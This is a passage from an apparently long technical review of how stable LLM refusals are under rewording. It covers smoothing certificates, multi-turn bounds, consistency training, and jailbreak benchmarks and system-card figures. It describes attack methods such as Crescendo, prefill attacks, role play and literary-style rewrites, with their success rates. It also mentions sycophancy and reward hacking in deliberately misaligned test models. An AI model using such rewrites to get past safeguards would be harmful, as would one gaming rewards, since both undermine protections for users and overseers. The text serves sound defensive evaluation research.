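They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. This more believable assumption multiplies the lower limit on α by 1 − ε. With ε = 5%, α in the example falls from 86% to 82%, and the guarantee for the vote falls only from 98% to 96%.

However, ε is supposed to hold for each suffix, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works 5% of the time after the changes, or that 5% of suffixes always work and the rest never do. In the second case, the vote would fail against all those that always work, and the overall rate of safe results in the example would be 93%, below the supposed guarantee of 96%. The estimate also comes from known attacks on two models, so it may not hold for a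 new attack or a newer model.

### Why character noise is not paraphrase

Both smoothing certificates cover attacks that stop working when a few characters change. A paraphrase doesn't depend on exact characters. If a model complies with a politely worded request for a forged passport, it will probably still comply when a tenth of the letters are wrong, because the request is still understandable. Most of the altered copies would then get an unsafe answer, so the result of the vote would also be unsafe.

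Counting changed characters is also a poor way to decide which requests mean the same thing. A limit of five changed characters would allow inserting "not", which can reverse a request, but would rule out most faithful paraphrases.

In experiments, SmoothLLM also reduced the success of PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, but its original certificate doesn't cover that attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also measured how character changes affect PAIR's prompts, and left changes of meaning and phrasing to future work. Neither certificate guarantees that a model will make the same decision when a user rewords a request.

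### Conversations with many turns

A safety guarantee for one message weakens quickly over a conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe on each turn, whatever happened on earlier turns, its chance of staying safe for all of ten turns is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This lower bound falls to about 36% for 20 turns and 8% for 50.

In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues tried to improve on this multiplication in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They represent the conversation up to each turn as a vector and group similar vectors into clusters. A model may be very safe while a conversation stays within one cluster and less safe when it moves to another. If the chance of staying safe is 0.98 on a turn within a cluster and 0.7 on a turn that moves between clusters, the guaranteed chance of staying safe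 throughout a 20-turn conversation with three moves is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. Using the lower value, 0.7, for every turn would give less than 0.1%. The gain depends on there being few moves, and an attacker has no reason to limit them.

Their second idea, safety persistence, concerns the distance between a conversation's vector and the region they define as unsafe. Let β be the minimum chance that a turn ends safely and also preserves a set fraction of that distance. The guarantee for k turns is then βᵏ. Liu and colleagues say this is better than multiplying together the minimum chance of ending each turn safely, provided β is higher than that chance. By their definitions, it can't be higher, because every turn that counts towards β also ends safely. For Llama 2, they estimated β at 0.79 and the chance of ending safely at 0.78, so the apparent gain must come from how they estimated the two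 numbers.

The table shows their results with both ideas combined. In the Crescendo attack, a user starts with innocent messages and gradually works towards a harmful request.

| Model | Stated guarantee, 5 turns | Simple multiplication, 5 turns | Observed safety under Crescendo, 5 turns | Stated guarantee, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 78% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% | 74% | 28% |
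| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 35% | 65% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 33% | 62% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 29% | 55% | 13% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 22% | 46% | 8% |

Even the best guarantee allows an unsafe answer in 45% of five-turn conversations. It covers only attackers who change up to five characters of a set message on each turn. Crescendo is outside that limit, so the guarantees don't apply to it, even though the observed results were all higher than the stated guarantees.

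The percentages are better read as estimates under random typing errors than as proven minimums. The theorem requires the lowest chance of safety over every permitted message and every safe state of the conversation. Liu and colleagues instead estimated the chances from 100 random samples per cluster, which could easily miss the worst message, and formed the clusters from harmless conversations, which may look nothing like an attack.

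Liu and colleagues say their method could cover paraphrases if someone supplied a single-turn guarantee for them. The certificates for character changes can't provide that guarantee, which would require a definition of which messages count as paraphrases and a proof that the model is safe on all of them or on a known share.

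## Why refusals flip and how training makes them steadier

No certificate yet covers paraphrases, but developers can still train a model to refuse more steadily. In a simple account of why refusals flip, the model gives each request a score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. The score could be how much more likely the model is to begin its answer with "Sorry" than with "Sure". Rewording a request changes its score a little, and the decision flips only if the score crosses the threshold.

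### Requests near the threshold

Suppose random rewordings shift the score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A request that scores 0.5 above the threshold then has a 31% chance of getting help in any one rewording and a 77% chance of getting help at least once in four independent rewordings. For a request that scores 3 above the threshold, those chances are 0.1% and 0.5%. Most flips would therefore come from the few requests near the threshold. Heverin, who describes refusal as a local decision boundary, found clustered failures that fit this pattern. Larsen's requests for song lyrics, where the right decision is unclear, are probably near the threshold too.

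The account also explains why steadier refusals can make a model less helpful. Adding 1 to every score would cut the first request's chance of flipping from 31% to 7%, but the model would also start refusing a harmless request that used to score 0.5 below the threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening any of several refusal-linked directions in a model's internal activity raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Refusals rose faster for some directions than for others, so a single score is a simplification.

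Individual words contribute to the score. The word substitutions in *Which Words a Model Fears* also removed 16% to 24% of refusals on the harmful prompts that XSTest pairs with its harmless ones. The three largest models lost more of their refusals on these prompts than the two smallest, although the reverse was true on the main test set. The margins of error are wide, but the results give no reason to assume that larger models' refusals depend less on particular words.

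### Shifts that don't average out

Random rewordings can also move the average score. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this "perturbation-induced bias". (They are a different group from Zhou, Yao and colleagues, who ran the five-wording study.) In symbols,

bias(x) = E[M(x + δ)] − M(x),

where M is one of the model's internal outputs, x is the original input and δ is a random change. The bias can differ from zero even when the average change is zero, because neural networks are not linear. If M(x) = x² and δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average output is x² + 1. The changes cancel out, but their effects don't.

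Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − φ, the output moves by less than

ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

on every one of m prompts, where C is an upper limit on the size of the bias and V is an upper limit on the variance of the movement. If every rewording lowered the score by exactly the same amount, V would be zero and the bias would be the whole problem.

If rewording lowers every score by 1 on average, a request that scores 1.5 above the threshold flips 31% of the time instead of 7%. Adding 1 to every score would bring the rate back to 7%. But if rewording lowers the scores of harmful requests and raises those of harmless ones, adding the same constant to every score can't correct both.

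The direction of the flips can suggest whether there is a bias. In the five-wording study, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's flips on Chinese translations went from safe to unsafe, which suggests a systematic shift. Responses to David and colleagues' mistyped requests flipped to refusal nearly as often as to compliance, which looks more like random scatter. Direction is only a rough clue, because a model that refuses nearly everything has few compliant responses that could flip to refusal.

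The proposed correction estimates the bias and subtracts it from the model's outputs. The estimate can be a constant or, for more flexibility, b(x) = w·x + β, where the weights w and the constant β come from comparing outputs on original and altered prompts. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers or retrain the whole model.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues tested the flexible version on classification tasks, using three open models that had received no chat or safety training. They chose tasks on which altering the prompt had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The table gives averages across tasks, with losses as a percentage of the original accuracy.

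| Change to the prompt | Model | Loss from the change | Share of loss recovered | Loss on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Format | Qwen 3 8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Text, such as typing errors | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Text, such as typing errors | Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
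| Text, such as typing errors | Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

The correction usually helps with altered prompts but makes the model worse on unaltered ones, so it is worth using only when alterations are common. None of these tasks involved refusals. In a safety-trained model, a correction that raised the scores of reworded harmful requests could also raise those of harmless requests and cause over-refusal.

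### An extra word or a different opening

Even one irrelevant word can change an answer. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a word such as "please", "banana" or an insult to the end of 900 harmless questions and limited each answer to one token. Random words lowered the accuracy of all seven models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 59.1% to 45.9%. Refusals stayed below 2.2% for every model and dataset, so they don't explain the drop.

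Much of the effect seems to come from the one-token limit. When the models could answer freely, random words lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.7%, and most of the differences across models were not statistically significant.

The first few characters of the answer can matter far more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B, before post-training, on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. They supplied the opening of each answer and let the model write the rest.

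| Supplied opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

Opening with "I'm sorry" acts like lowering the threshold for refusal, because it makes the model refuse almost everything. Replacing the space before "Okay," with a full stop and two line breaks makes the model refuse more than twice as many unsafe prompts and fewer safe ones, so this opening must improve how well the model separates the two.

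Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, in which "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. After the paragraph break, the model tends to discuss the user's request before answering, whereas after the space it tends to answer straight away. The benefit didn't carry over to two Qwen3 base models, in which the opening with the paragraph break lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. The experiment changed the answer rather than the request, so it doesn't measure how often a user's rewording would cause a flip.

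### Training a model to match its plain answer

Consistency training is designed to remove such flips. A developer pairs a plain prompt with a version that contains something irrelevant, then trains the model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the plain one. The model's own behaviour on the plain prompt is the target, so nobody has to write the right answer.

#### Matching the output or the internal activity

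In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired harmful requests from HarmBench with hostile versions that, for example, added role play or hid the request among harmless ones. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the hostile version, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

They compared two kinds of training:

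- Output version: the model first writes an answer y to the plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the hostile one. The loss is −Σₜ log P(yₜ | hostile prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model finds each token of its earlier answer likely.
- Activation version: the model learns to process the two prompts alike. The loss is the average of ‖h(hostile) − h₀(plain)‖² over all layers, where h is the model's internal activity and h₀ is its activity before training. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token proved unstable.

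The experiments used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, the first two results columns show how often hostile prompts from two test sets succeeded, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
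| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

The output version stopped far more attacks, but it also led Gemini to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Part of Gemini's gain therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing. Gemma 3 27B became safer with a smaller increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The harmless test sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding the usual training examples of harmless prompts with helpful answers would reduce these unnecessary refusals.

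The effect of output training against jailbreaks on general ability varied. Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after the training. The untrained model scored 90.3%, but in a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% after the same training, up slightly from 81.4%.

Training a model on its own answers did not always work best. For Gemma 3 4B, training on refusals written by the previous generation of Gemma cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for output consistency training. It also made the model refuse more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

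#### Learning from fresh answers

The output version uses answers that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads a model to memorise the wording of its training examples. In their on-policy version, the model keeps writing new answers to the hostile prompt as it learns. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain prompt and scores each token of those answers. The loss for a token is

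log P(token | model, hostile prompt) − log P(token | frozen copy, plain prompt),

with both probabilities also depending on the answer so far. Suppose that the model begins its answer to the hostile prompt with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the frozen copy begins its answer to the plain prompt with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99%. The loss is 4.4 for "Sure" and −1.6 for "Sorry", or 3.2 on average. Training lowers that average, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

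Han and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on 100 HarmBench requests and hostile rewrites of them, then tested the models against jailbreaks on 100 other requests. Attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests before training, 0% to 1% after on-policy training, and 0% to 4% after output training, so these tests show little difference between the two methods.

In a harder test, an attack model learned to attack each trained model, and on-policy training still stopped about 99% of attacks. Han and colleagues give inconsistent figures for output training. Their abstract reports a defence rate of 87%, their introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests, and their results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%. On-policy training did better than all three figures, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

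The two methods differ more clearly in their effect on general ability. Output training against jailbreaks left gpt-oss-20b with single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability. Output training also caused significantly more over-refusal in that model. On-policy training also had a side effect when Han and colleagues used it to teach models to mention safety hazards, as Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

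Some of the hostile rewrites may also have changed which response is correct. One asks for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim. Han and colleagues count a refusal as correct because the plain request asked for a working scam script, but a screenwriter might reasonably argue that the model should write the scene.

Consistency pairs never show a model when its decision should change. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested training pairs that do, such as a harmless prompt that asks for a factual explanation of an event and a harmful one that asks the model to argue for a position on it. Adding such pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts, so they could complement consistency training.

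#### Comparing four targets

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the output and activation versions with two new ones. One matches activity inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and uses a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity. The other matches attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.

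Averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the attention version reduced jailbreaks the most, but its lead over the activation version was within the margin of error. Only the output version worked against prefill attacks, in which someone supplies the first words of a compliant answer, and it removed all the extra compliance these attacks caused. The other versions match activity on text that the two prompts share, but a prefill attack acts through the start of the answer.

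Gautam and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed within 0.02% of the untrained models' scores. The other two studies found much larger losses. However, Gautam and colleagues' main safety measures don't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model could do well on them by refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Stability on new perturbations

A model can become stable under the perturbations in its training data without becoming stable under others. Stability can therefore have its own generalisation gap, as it did in Ford and colleagues' image classifier. Evaluators need to test models on new kinds of perturbation as well as new requests.

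Irpan and colleagues tested a mix of attacks that appeared in training and attacks that did not. If half of their WildguardTest prompts used familiar attacks and none of those worked, the overall attack success rate of 8.4% against Gemini after output training would mean a rate of 16.8% for unfamiliar attacks. Separate rates for the two groups would show how often unfamiliar attacks actually succeeded. Han and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of generalisation because they tested new requests and their adaptive attacker could search for new wordings.

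Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one kind of problem and tested it on others. In the table, sycophancy is relative to the untrained model. Frustration is the average score, out of 10, for text resembling distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Extra compliance from prefills |
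|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy (feed-forward version) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks (output version) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration (output version) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against jailbreaks improved every measure except resistance to jailbreaks. This conflicts with the result of Irpan and colleagues, who greatly reduced jailbreaks in the same model with the same kind of loss. The untrained model's failure rates also differ between the two studies, so the tests were not identical. The gains from consistency training may also depend heavily on the choice of pairs and settings. Training against frustration made jailbreaks succeed much more often. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

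Another of their experiments showed mixed generalisation. Biographical facts about a notorious person can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. Output training on facts about Hitler stopped models from adopting the identities of 43 other people and characters, but none of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

These studies mostly cover hostile additions and rewrites, so they provide little evidence about typing errors, translations and plain paraphrases. To find out whether training makes refusals steadier in general, a developer would need to keep whole kinds of perturbation out of the training data. For example, the developer could train on role play and typing errors, then measure flips and over-refusal on translations.

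### Copying the plain answer's mistakes

Consistency training also copies any mistake in the model's answer to the plain prompt into its answers to reworded versions. In the opening example, perfect consistency with the canonical wording would make Model B behave like Model A. The union rate would fall from 25% to 5%, but the average failure rate would stay at 5%, because the five requests that failed in the canonical wording would now fail in all five wordings.

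Making a model more consistent can even raise its average unsafe rate. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated every rewording in the five-wording study as it treated the canonical prompt, its union rate would have fallen from 27.8% to 14.9%, so someone who tried several wordings would have succeeded less often. But its average unsafe rate would have risen from 10.2% to 14.9%, making a single wording chosen at random more likely to succeed.

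In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They compared seven methods, including the output and activation versions. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method, but the best methods reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) in 80% of runs.

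They argue that consistency training tends to suppress faults that appear only in some contexts and strengthen faults that are already stable. For methods that sample several answers and train on the highest-scoring one, they prove that selection makes a fault more common if answers with higher scores are more likely to contain it. In their experiments, training on the model's own answers without any selection accounted for much of the improvement in unstable faults, which suggests that selection is not the main cause. Because they chose the faults and trained them into the model, their percentages don't show how often this would happen to an ordinary model.

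Irpan and colleagues avoided copying unsafe answers by keeping only pairs in which the model had refused the plain request. This filter depends on a judge that can recognise a safe answer, and it doesn't correct the model's behaviour on harmful requests that it already answers when they are worded plainly. A developer has to find those failures by measuring the pass rate on plain prompts and correct them with other training.

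## How benchmarks and safety reports use the two measures

A paired test can reveal both failures on plain prompts and failures caused by rewording. The evaluator gives the model each harmful request twice, once in its original form and once reworded to get around the model's safeguards, and the judge labels both answers by the same rules. The fullest public example comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks.

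### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. The researchers also applied jailbreak techniques from earlier research and from practitioners to these requests, and reported results for eleven of the techniques.

The main score is the resilience gap:

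resilience gap = safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack.

Across all models and hazards, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The resilience gap, which is the drop in the share of safe answers, is therefore 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the hazards, from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
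|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |

Violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate on plain requests and the largest gap. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more refusals to break in the hazards that models refuse most often. They add that hazards with a high unsafe rate on plain requests have less room to get worse, but this can't explain much, because a rate of 20% could still rise by 80 points. Chance may also contribute, because a hazard that happens to get a low plain rate automatically gets a larger gap, and violent crime's rate of 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models).

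An answer can count as unsafe here without being unsafe compliance. The judge scores whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. For most hazards, the top score on either makes the answer unsafe, so one that endorses a crime but gives no usable help would still count as unsafe.

#### Models that did better under attack

The average gap differed sharply between smaller and larger models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that the five larger ones did about half a point better under attack on average. Three of the five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

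Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may have failed to understand disguised answers, or the generation settings may have affected the result. The models may also have learned to recognise the format of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way. Running harmless requests through the same attacks would help test this last explanation, because such models would refuse those too. The benchmark contains only harmful requests, although Maple and colleagues say they may in future separate refusals based on format from those based on harmful content.

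A small or negative resilience gap doesn't show that a model's decisions are stable either. The gap compares two averages, which can be close even when many individual decisions change, so it needs to be reported with a flip rate or a union rate.

#### Errors by the judge

Maple and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 859 answers, most of which one person had labelled. The judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe.

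The judge can't have made errors at these rates in the benchmark itself. It would then have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 1.56% for plain requests about violent crime. The benchmark probably contained more clear refusals, which are easy to label. Whatever the reason, the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

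The judge's errors could also affect the gap. Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to assess than answers to plain requests. If the judge's false-alarm rate were about eight points higher under attack, that alone would produce the average gap of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe rates are imprecise and that the errors may not cancel out when models are compared, which is partly why they don't publish each model's results by hazard.

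#### How they chose the requests

The score on plain requests comes from prompts selected partly by how models answered them, so it isn't an ordinary held-out pass rate. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts from a public practice set on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then picked 24 that were clear, direct and easy to transform.

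This procedure leaves out every prompt that all 12 models handled safely, which probably makes the plain unsafe rate higher than it would be for the whole practice set. But the prompts are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. That would lower the plain rate and widen the gap, because the attack prompts are secret. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from a hidden set, which would remove this second problem.

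### A much larger drop with other rewrites

The size of the drop also depends on how the evaluator disguises the requests. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from MLCommons's collection in five styles borrowed from literature and scholarship. Across the 31 models tested, the plain requests drew unsafe answers 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55%. The rate ranged from about 37% for the least effective style to about 65% for the most effective.

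Models differed widely, as these results for the rewrites show:

| Model | Unsafe answers to rewrites |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0% |

The MLCommons test also included two of these models. GPT-OSS 120B had a resilience gap of only 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B had a negative one. Taken alone, these gaps could suggest that attacks hardly affect the two models, but the literary rewrites suggest that both are easy to jailbreak.

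Some of the disagreement may come from the judging. Galisai and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models, all of which were also among the models tested. The judges saw each answer without the request that prompted it and were instructed to label doubtful cases unsafe. The benchmark also includes requests for financial, legal, medical and electoral advice. MLCommons left these requests out because its standard allows full answers to them if the answers carry a disclaimer. Election advice had the highest unsafe rate of any category in the rewrites, at 69%, and some of those answers might pass under the MLCommons rules.

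These differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same judges found few unsafe answers to the plain requests and the rate rose in every category of harm. The cause is less certain, because each rewrite added an analytical task as well as changing the style. Galisai and colleagues conclude that models detect the familiar wording of harmful requests rather than what the user is trying to obtain. Testing the new style without the task, and the task with the plain request, would show how much each contributes.

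### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of the refusal figures in them are pass rates, and results from tests of resistance to attack appear separately.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has one set of results for harmful requests in a single message, one for harmless requests, and one for conversations of several turns. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on the same subject in the card for the models that followed in November.)

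The results for single messages are averages over prompts, so they can't show whether the model answered one wording of a request and refused another. The conversation tests vary how a user pursues a harmful goal, but a change in the result could come from the extra turns as well as from the wording. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1's behaviour with and without the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website, and found that the instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. This paired comparison varied the developer's instructions rather than the user's wording.

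When pass rates are near 100%, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in failures. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84% of single harmful requests, 1.4 points fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview therefore failed on about 2.2% of requests, nearly three times the rate of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

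OpenAI's evaluations hub describes a similar mixture of tests, with a standard set of prompts, a harder "challenge" set and separate jailbreak tests. For the first two, an automatic judge checks whether the model avoids unsafe answers and helps with harmless requests. The challenge set is useful when models score close to 100% on the standard one, but the difference between the two scores isn't a resilience gap. The requests themselves may be harder, so a lower score doesn't show that wording changed the model's decision.

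OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The test used difficult requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to break the model. Requests from real use make the test more relevant to users than prompts written for a benchmark, but because the test set was chosen for difficulty, the results can't show the failure rate across all requests.

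Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The warning concerns tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, but the reasoning applies equally to refusals.

Public comparisons of Google's models with others also rely on pass rates. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that averages five tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the difference came from HarmBench, where Gemini scored 0.65 and the other two scored above 0.9. The average can hide a serious weakness, as it did for Grok-4, which averaged 0.84 despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench. Grok-4 scored at least 0.92 on each of the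 other four tests, one of which measures social bias rather than refusals.

#### The EU's code of practice

Official rules could influence which measure developers use. Galisai and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers to be able to demonstrate control when attackers vary their approach, in a way that others can audit. Under this interpretation, a pass rate on familiar, plainly worded harmful prompts would not be enough.

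They go further and say that probably no developer's results would guarantee compliance with EU requirements on robustness. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because they name no maximum failure rate that the code allows, and a test of five writing styles covers only a small part of what an attacker might do. The results give developers a reason to test such rewrites, but don't establish that any developer has broken a rule.

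### Keeping, replacing or pairing the measures

A benchmark or safety report can keep the held-out pass rate as its headline figure, replace it with a stability score, or give both together.

The best reason to keep the pass rate is that it estimates how often the model behaves safely for a service's users, provided the test prompts are a random sample of that service's requests. Young comes close to this position in recommending that generalisation to new prompts be the main measure for guardrail models. A pass rate also measures whether the model is right, which a stability score doesn't.

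Replacing the pass rate with a stability score makes most sense when nearly every model scores near the maximum. All six models with HELM Safety scores got between 0.92 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, which leaves little room to tell them apart, but a stability score could still separate them. Stability also seems closer to what matters for misuse, because someone who wants harmful help won't stop after one refusal.

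Several organisations favour using two measures together. Maple and colleagues describe safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, and want readers to consider a model's abilities as well. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* presents the consortium's safety and jailbreak benchmarks side by side because systems that work well in normal use can fail under attack. Galisai and colleagues want developers to supplement tests of plain requests with tests that keep the harmful aim but change the style. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest, suggests that developers publish attack success rates under paired test conditions and review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points.

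#### Cost

An evaluator can use pairing without labelling more answers by testing fewer requests in more wordings, with a modest loss of precision. Suppose a developer can label 3,000 answers and the model fails 5% of the time. With 3,000 requests in one wording each, the pass rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 600 requests in five wordings each, the standard error is at most 0.9 points, even if the model always treats all five wordings alike. The second design also lets the developer measure the flip rate and the union rate.

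Writing good rewordings, checking that they preserve the request, and repeating runs to measure the noise floor all take extra resources. This justifies starting with only a few rewordings, but not omitting them. Evaluators might save more by using ordinary rewordings for every release and resource-intensive attacks only for the most dangerous subjects.

#### Comparing models and versions

A pass rate is easy to compare over time if the test set and the judge stay the same. A stability score also depends on the list of perturbations, which evaluators have to update as attackers change their methods. The resilience gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The baseline for text models had also shrunk to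 264 prompts, from the 1,200 that MLCommons reported.

Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations to keep pace with the ways people try to misuse its models, according to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. A new model's score on the updated tests can be compared with an old model's only if the old model takes them too. Running at least one previous model on every new version of a test would allow this comparison at little extra cost.

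The resilience gap creates a further problem for comparisons, because it can favour the less safe of two models:

| Model | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 18% | 17 points |
| Q | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

Model P is much safer in both conditions, but it has the larger gap. Cisco's 15-point rule would flag Model P for review but not Model Q, although another rule might flag Model Q. So the gap shouldn't be used to rank models. Reports of the gap should include the two rates used to calculate it, and any limit for releasing a model should apply to those rates.

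MLCommons partly avoids this by grading a model on its unsafe rate in each condition rather than on the gap. Most of its grades compare the model with a reference model. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. With 264 plain requests, a single failure gives a rate of 0.38%, so a model needs a perfect score to earn that grade. Even if the requests were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the limit, and pairing does not change that.

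#### Choosing the perturbations

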